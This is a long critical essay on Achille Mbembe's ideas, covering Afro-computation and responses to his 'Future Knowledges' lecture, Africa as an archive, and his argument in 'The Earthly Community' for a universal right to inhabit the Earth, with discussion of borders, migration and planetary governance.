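The Abiola Lecture, "Future Knowledges", remains unpublished, though a video of it is online. Mbembe began with South African students who wanted to decolonise their universities. He argued that this should mean treating different traditions of knowledge as equals, without purging European ones. He then turned to "Afro-computation", the revolution the mobile phone had brought to Africa, and the precolonial ideas he thought it echoed. *African Studies Review* published a set of responses in March 2021.

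Newell and Pype are the most sympathetic. They compare the internet to the "second world" of the occult, an invisible realm that in many African societies determines people's health and fortune. In Abidjan, where Newell studied scammers who conduct online romances with foreigners, people believe the scams work only through sorcery, which sacrifices bodily vitality for gains in the virtual world. Newell argues that smartphones behave like witches, draining wealth and strength from their owners. This version of the analogy improves on Mbembe's talk of flexibility because it accounts for harm. However, the two editors reject the word "precolonial" because they think it suggests a pure and uniform Africa and erases centuries of contact with the rest of the world.

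Geschiere worries that praise for "African" flexibility could turn culture into a fixed essence and feed identity politics. He prefers another explanation from the same lecture, which links this flexibility to Africa's position as the last territory that capital has not fully subdued. He connects it with the work of Joseph Tonda, a sociologist in Libreville who writes about *éblouissement*, the way people are dazzled by images they have made themselves. People in Libreville and Brazzaville have long had to live without a clear boundary between the real and the fake. Geschiere wonders whether their experience could help Western publics who now face "alternative facts".

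One of Geschiere's observations counts against Mbembe, although Geschiere does not use it that way. In the villages where Geschiere worked, people always disputed accusations of witchcraft, and an accusation could rebound on the accuser. At a conference in Yaoundé in 2005, he watched a film of a girl denouncing her elders as witches, and the audience, mostly students, sided with her unanimously. (Mbembe, who saw a copy later, thought the scene was staged.) Geschiere concludes that the screen fixes what used to be fluid. If so, digital media may destroy the flexibility that they supposedly share with older African thought.

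Bernal agrees that Africans anticipated part of digital life, but she thinks they did so through their social networks. Eritreans abroad took to the internet early because they already kept up dense political and family ties across borders, and she thinks social media have brought northern societies closer to this pattern. She sees nothing specifically African in people's attachment to their phones, since BlackBerry owners in the north were attached to theirs too. The difference is that for many Africans the phone was their first personal device.

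Her main disagreement with Mbembe is political. She is surprised that Mbembe, who wrote "Necropolitics," is so optimistic, and asks, "What happens when necropolitics are digitized?" African governments have shut down the internet during protests, and Ethiopia has reportedly installed spyware on the computers of Ethiopians living in the United States. Her criticism is fairer to the lecture than to his later newspaper essay, in which he warned of "micro-fascism" spreading through digital media.

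Peter Bloom, whose article Newell and Pype summarise, asks who collects the profits. He gives the example of a television partnership in which the Ghanaian state owns 30 per cent of the company and the Malaysian state owns 70 per cent. He fears that admiration for precolonial flexibility will distract people from such arrangements and from the flow of African data to foreign companies.

Another contributor, Bahi, asks in the subtitle of *Future Knowledges* (2021) whether this is a futurist "Afrotopia" without African researchers. The lecture is about whose knowledge counts, but Newell and Pype agree that it largely passes over African thinkers who have written about decolonising knowledge, among them Nyamnjoh, Tonda and Mahmood Mamdani. They admit that many of the responses do the same. Bahi also thinks Mbembe misrepresents the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji as hostile to all outside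 knowledge, when Hountondji wanted to bring local knowledge into living research.

### Archive and "Africanisation"

In Bergen, Mbembe made a broader case for Africa as an archive for the world. He said that planetary problems call for a "planetary library", and that some people would see including Africa in it as "mere provocation". He blamed this reaction on a Western habit of defining the continent by what it lacks, such as writing. He replied that African societies stored memory in images and objects as well as in speech, and that scholars have gathered extensive material on their rituals, myths and sculpture over the past century and a half.

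In most of Africa, colonial rule fell entirely within that period, so the archive contains the ethnography that Coates distrusts. Even so, the idea of an archive is easier to defend than the claim about a digital past, because people can learn from a Yoruba idea even if the Bamileke never held it and Amazonians also did.

In "Brutalisme", Mbembe went further and wrote of an "Africanization" of the planetary condition. This is close to the Comaroffs' claim in *Theory from the South* (2012) that the rest of the world is becoming like Africa, although Mbembe later declined to endorse that claim "wholesale". Bernal finds the Comaroffs' argument compelling and was puzzled that Mbembe had not mentioned it in the lecture.

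Mbembe did accept that insecurity has spread, but that alone does not make African thought a good guide to living with it. The 2017 essay contains a possible link, as Mbembe says there that volatility taught people to repurpose things and that repair became "the very condition for survival". If he is right, the skills he admires come partly from deprivation, and people elsewhere could learn from them while still trying to remove the conditions that made them necessary.

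## The right to inhabit the Earth

Mbembe draws on the idea in African thought that people share life with other beings. In the 2022 English edition of "The Earthly Community", he applies this idea to the question of who may live where, and concludes that everyone may live on the Earth because nobody owns it.

### The argument

For Mbembe, the Earth differs from other planets because it is hospitable, meaning it has room for more than one kind of being. It existed before its inhabitants, and none of them could live without it. Life has survived several mass extinctions here, though he warns that it may not always do so.

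The inhabitants also shape the Earth. They form alliances, divide the ground into parcels, write rules for its use, fight over it and redistribute what it yields. Mbembe accepts this but denies that it amounts to ownership, which he defines as holding "full powers" over a thing. No person or state has such powers over the Earth. People can harness its forces with machines, but they cannot control the sources of its life.

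Mbembe adds that landowners hold their plots only temporarily, since they lose the use of them at death. Humans are therefore inhabitants of the Earth among many others, and most of them are passers-by. At best they are guardians, who look after the Earth for a while between earlier and later generations.

Mbembe argues for a right of shelter. Each person acquires an unconditional right of lodging on the Earth by "being alive" and "being here", without needing a property title. It is a right to dwell in a place, but not to do anything one likes with it. Since everyone has this right, inhabiting the Earth means making room for others, including nonhuman beings. Mbembe says that this birthright comes before all other rights and entitles everyone to a share.

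Mbembe compares the right to inhabit the Earth to the right to breathe, but land is scarcer than air. Nobody can fence off air, and one person's breathing normally leaves plenty for others, whereas two families cannot both have the same room. A right to a share of the land therefore needs a rule about how much each person may take, and Mbembe does not supply one.

### A community, and the last utopia

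Roman jurists held that some things, such as the air and the sea, were common to all. Mbembe calls the Earth a "community" rather than a "common thing". He argues that no one could appropriate the Earth, because it has an immaterial dimension.

The difference between common ownership and community matters because people who own something in common can agree to divide it, sell it or use it up. If humanity owned the Earth in common, living people could decide to exhaust it, and neither animals nor future generations would have standing to object. Members of a community do not own the Earth, so they have no right to do any of this, even if they all agree.

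Mbembe does not always keep to this distinction. In Eurozine he writes of a planet that "rightfully belongs to all of us", and in the Noema interview he argues that people have a right to travel because the Earth belongs to everyone. Both claims treat the Earth as a thing held in common. He could instead argue that nobody has a title strong enough to keep others out.

The book's subtitle calls the Earth "the last utopia". A utopia is usually a place that does not exist. Everyone already lives on the Earth, but there is not yet a way of living on it that leaves nobody out. In its notice for the French edition, La Découverte explains the phrase by saying that people can relate to the Earth only as inhabitants and passers-by. Mbembe told his audience in Bergen that living things have no other refuge, which makes the Earth the last utopia in a plainer sense as well.

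### Does death rule out property?

When a landowner dies, their use of the land ends, but the title passes by law to their heirs. Companies, churches and states can also hold land for centuries while their members come and go.

Thomas Jefferson used a similar premise in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the Earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it but must not ruin it for others. He concluded that nobody has a natural right to decide who gets their land after they die, and that inheritance depends on a society's laws. Mortality supports that conclusion, but it does not rule out owning land while alive.

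Mbembe's point that nobody has "full powers" over the Earth is a stronger argument that nobody owns it, but it too proves less than he wants. Governments tax land, restrict building on it and sometimes take it for roads, so a homeowner could agree that nobody has full powers over the Earth and still own a house. The argument can support only a limit on ownership, under which no title may leave another person without anywhere to live. That is a weaker claim than that nobody owns the Earth, but it is enough for the right of shelter.

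Mbembe had earlier given the word "owner" a more generous meaning. In *Blacks From Elsewhere and the Right of Abode*, his Ruth First Memorial Lecture in Johannesburg, Mbembe (2019) recalled the stories he grew up with, in which owning land meant caring for it and for everyone who lived on it, in memory of earlier generations and on behalf of later ones. This is close to what he later calls guardianship.

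The same lecture also complicates his argument about death. He says that in the deepest African traditions, burial entitles a person to a piece of the earth and can found a lineage there. On that view, death starts a claim to land. It may be only a claim to belong, but people who want to expel newcomers often cite their ancestors' graves. An ethics of the passer-by needs an answer to them other than the shortness of life.

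### Schmitt and Glissant

Mbembe contrasts his earthly community with Schmitt's *nomos* of the Earth, in which law begins with seizing land. In Schmitt's account, European states limited their wars with one another partly by treating overseas land as open to seizure. A heading in the German edition of Mbembe's book pairs the *nomos* of the Earth with a "racial *nomos*".

Mbembe puts the right to dwell first and judges every division of land by it. He and Schmitt disagree about what gives a border its authority. For Mbembe, the past seizure of a territory cannot justify refusing other people a place on it. This does not refute Schmitt's history, since a legal order can begin in conquest even if the conquest was wrong.

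Mbembe's alternative to seizure is disappropriation, or giving up the claim to own. He takes the idea from Édouard Glissant (1928–2011), a poet and philosopher from Martinique, who connected it with the All-World (*Tout-Monde*), his term for a world of many centres that form one another through their relations. According to Mbembe, the All-World is incompatible both with closed identities, whether based on territory, nation, race or religion, and with the universalism of the colonisers, who took themselves as the model for everyone. The All-World also requires people to discover the limits of what they know.

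Disappropriation therefore covers knowledge as well as land. Mbembe wants people to look at history from several places at once and to use many archives. In the Noema interview he says that the French word for knowledge, *connaissance*, literally means "being born together". This is a pun, since the word comes from the Latin for getting to know, but it expresses his idea that people should let what they learn from others change them. He thinks this work is needed to dismantle the "colonial library", the Congolese philosopher V. Y. Mudimbe's term for the Western writing that defined Africa for its readers.

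Mbembe says that sharing and repairing the Earth means listening and seeing in this way, which is not much help to someone who has lost a farm. Many South African families whom apartheid governments evicted want their land back, with a title deed. If nobody can own the Earth, it is unclear what they can claim. Mbembe could reply that eviction violated their right to dwell and to have a share, which would also protect tenants and herders who never had a deed. But under disappropriation, the evicted families would then be expected to loosen their hold on land they had only just recovered. He writes that calls to "decolonize" are of limited interest unless they lead to disappropriation, but he does not say whether those who took the most should give it up first.

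### A migrant at the border

Suppose a woman from Zimbabwe arrives at the South African border without permission to enter. An official tells her that she comes from another country and has no right to be in South Africa. On Mbembe's view, she did not choose her birthplace, and South Africa controls its territory but does not own that part of the Earth. He holds that she has a right of lodging because she is alive and here.

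The official could reply that she already has lodging in Zimbabwe. The argument so far gives everyone a place on the Earth, but not necessarily one in South Africa. The word "passer-by" makes this gap easy to miss. Everyone passes through the world in the sense that everyone dies, but this is also true of someone who never leaves home, so it does not establish a right to cross borders.

A right to inhabit the Earth supports admitting a refugee, because the place she came from is no longer safe. Eurozine's essay describes bombing, poisoned soil and ruined towns, and presents survivors' search for safety elsewhere as unsurprising. But Mbembe needs another argument for admitting someone who left a safe home to find better work.

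One such reason is equality. Mbembe objects that Europeans claim a freedom to move around the planet that they deny to others. In the Mail & Guardian he writes that border officials supposedly admit those who pose the lowest risk, but that this risk calculation mostly serves to discriminate "along the colour line". This is a good argument against selective borders, but a state could answer it by closing its border to everyone.

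In the Noema interview, Mbembe says that most people of African descent have been unable to move freely since the beginning of the modern age, and that when they had to move, it was often in chains. In a 2018 Tanner Lecture at Yale, he traced this history through plantations, American chain gangs and the labour reserves of southern Africa. Colonial governments then drew borders that turned each African into "a potential illegal migrant". Africans lost control of their movement when they lost their sovereignty, so he thinks decolonisation will remain unfinished until they recover both.

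South Africa fits this history closely. Apartheid governments used pass laws to control where black South Africans could live and work. In his Johannesburg lecture, Mbembe argues that the democratic state now uses much of that system against black foreigners. He says that people with an expired asylum visa face a fine or up to five years in prison, and that refugees must now wait ten years, up from five, to apply for permanent residence.

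If he is right, the official who turns the woman away is continuing an old wrong, which gives her a stronger complaint than a general right to travel would. But only some people can make that complaint. A shopkeeper from Bangladesh in the same queue would have to rely on the universal right. Mbembe's demands in Johannesburg are mainly for Africans and people of African descent, though at Yale he wanted to open the continent to anyone who ties their fate to it.

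Ilea connects Mbembe's idea of hospitality with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, for whom strangers have a right not to be treated as enemies when they arrive in another country. This right allowed them to visit but not to settle. Mbembe speaks of visiting in the Noema interview, but the right of lodging in the book is a right to dwell. At Yale he said he wanted to keep his distance from Kant, and from liberals who would simply add people to the goods, capital and services that can cross borders freely.

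Mbembe's own model is precolonial Africa, where he says borders existed but people expected to cross them. Newcomers could join a community through trade, marriage or religion, and were not limited to being either citizens or foreigners. This could let the woman join a community before she qualified for citizenship. But Mbembe also says of these societies, "You dominated by integrating foreigners." A community may welcome people because it wants dependants, so she would need protection from her hosts as well as admission.

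He also expects open borders to cause less permanent migration than people fear. Until the early 1980s, he says, Cameroonians could travel to France with an identity card, and most went home, though he gives no figures. Even if he is right about Cameroon, one route between two countries is weak evidence of what would happen if every border opened.

### When the "we" includes viruses

Mbembe calls the new "we" the in-common. In the e-flux essay, he bases it on mutuality, solidarity and shared vulnerability, so people do not need a common identity to belong. He calls racism the greatest obstacle to it, because racism is the wish to be separate. This account makes good sense for humans, but it is less clear how it applies to the viruses and machines that his "we" also includes.

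Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. If existing is enough to deserve a place on the Earth, the virus deserved one too and eradicating it was wrong, which few people would accept. Mbembe could say that humans should learn to live with viruses in general while defending themselves against particular ones, but he would then need a rule for deciding which are too dangerous to live with.

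Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman interviewed Mbembe for Noema before writing *The Politics of the Planetary* (2026). They credit the concept of the planetary to Spivak and Chakrabarty and do not mention Mbembe in their account of its origins. They want the non-human world to have political power, but they point out that planetary systems "cannot reciprocate obligations". That is a problem for an in-common founded on mutuality, because a person can have obligations to a river that the river cannot return.

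Machines raise a different difficulty because they usually have owners. If a town and a data centre need the same water, treating the data centre as a member of the community could just give its owner a second say in who gets it.

When the Noema interviewers asked who should speak for the planet, Mbembe replied that some people will always speak for it and others against it, and that the first step is to listen. He believes plants and forests have their own forms of speech. But people have to interpret them, and they may disagree or have something to gain.

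Mbembe does not expect humans to agree either. He says that people may have to "let go of the dream of reconcilability" and find ways to live with lasting disagreement without civil war. He is surely right that peace cannot depend on everyone agreeing. But people who disagree about whether to open a border still have to decide, and he proposes no procedure for deciding.

### Rights that no state grants

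Mbembe wants a new generation of rights that do not depend on the nation-state. One is a universal right to breathe, by which he means a right to take part in the flows of life that sustain everyone. Another is a universal right to mobility, which would make the world nearly borderless.

In the Johannesburg lecture, Mbembe accepts that states currently have the legal right to decide whom they admit. He says South Africa could deport him the next morning and he could do little about it, but he would still believe that he was not a foreigner there. For him, the common right to inhabit the Earth is more fundamental than any law. People can have a moral right before anyone enforces it, as enslaved people had a right to freedom before the law recognised it. But someone wrongly refused entry at a border also needs that right to be enforced.

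Mbembe wants institutions to follow subsidiarity, the principle that each problem should be handled at the lowest level that can deal with it. He agrees with Blake and Gilman that planetary bodies should deal with planetary problems and local bodies with local ones, with a reduced role for nation-states in between. He adds that the nation-state is recent in Africa and need not last forever.

Migration is hard to place in this scheme. A planetary body could guarantee a right to move, but towns would have to provide the houses and school places. The planetary body would also need authority over states that object. Noema's *The Third Great Decentering* reports that Blake and Gilman acknowledge they have not yet found a solid basis for the legitimacy of an authority above the nation-state. Mbembe endorses their scheme, so he faces this problem too.

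Mbembe hopes a different kind of democracy will help. An abstract of his earlier essay, *Democracy as a Community of Life*, defines power as the capacity to control and redistribute the means of human survival and ecological sustainability. By that definition, people should have a say over water, food and shelter as well as over who governs them. In Bergen he said democracy should be a "community of life" and more than a technology of government, and that it must first free itself from necropolitics. But he described this democracy as still to come, and did not say who would vote in it or how it would make a state obey.

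Until then, enforcement depends largely on existing states. Kevin Okoth asks in the London Review of Books how anyone can speak of a revised multilateralism when the most powerful nations ignore basic principles of international law. He recalls that Mbembe criticised South African students for making "impossible demands" when they asked universities for free education, which only the state could provide. Mbembe's own call to abolish borders is open to a similar complaint, since no existing authority could abolish them all. In Eurozine, Mbembe himself describes it as daring to imagine the impossible.

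His proposals for Africa are more practical, because he addresses them to governments that could carry them out. In Johannesburg he called for a moratorium on deportations, visa waivers between African countries and a gradual end to colonial borders. He also wants African states to grant a right of abode to one another's citizens and to people of African descent worldwide, an idea he takes from Ghana. This right depends on a state granting it, however, and in Ghana that requires a minister's decision and the president's approval.

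Mbembe proposes that African states invest heavily in modern borders during a transitional decade, with electronic permits, scanners and biometric systems. He hopes that managing borders better will make them easier to remove later. Yet elsewhere he treats biometric controls as part of the machinery that keeps unwanted people out. A government that decided to keep its borders after all would still have the equipment and the fingerprints it had collected.
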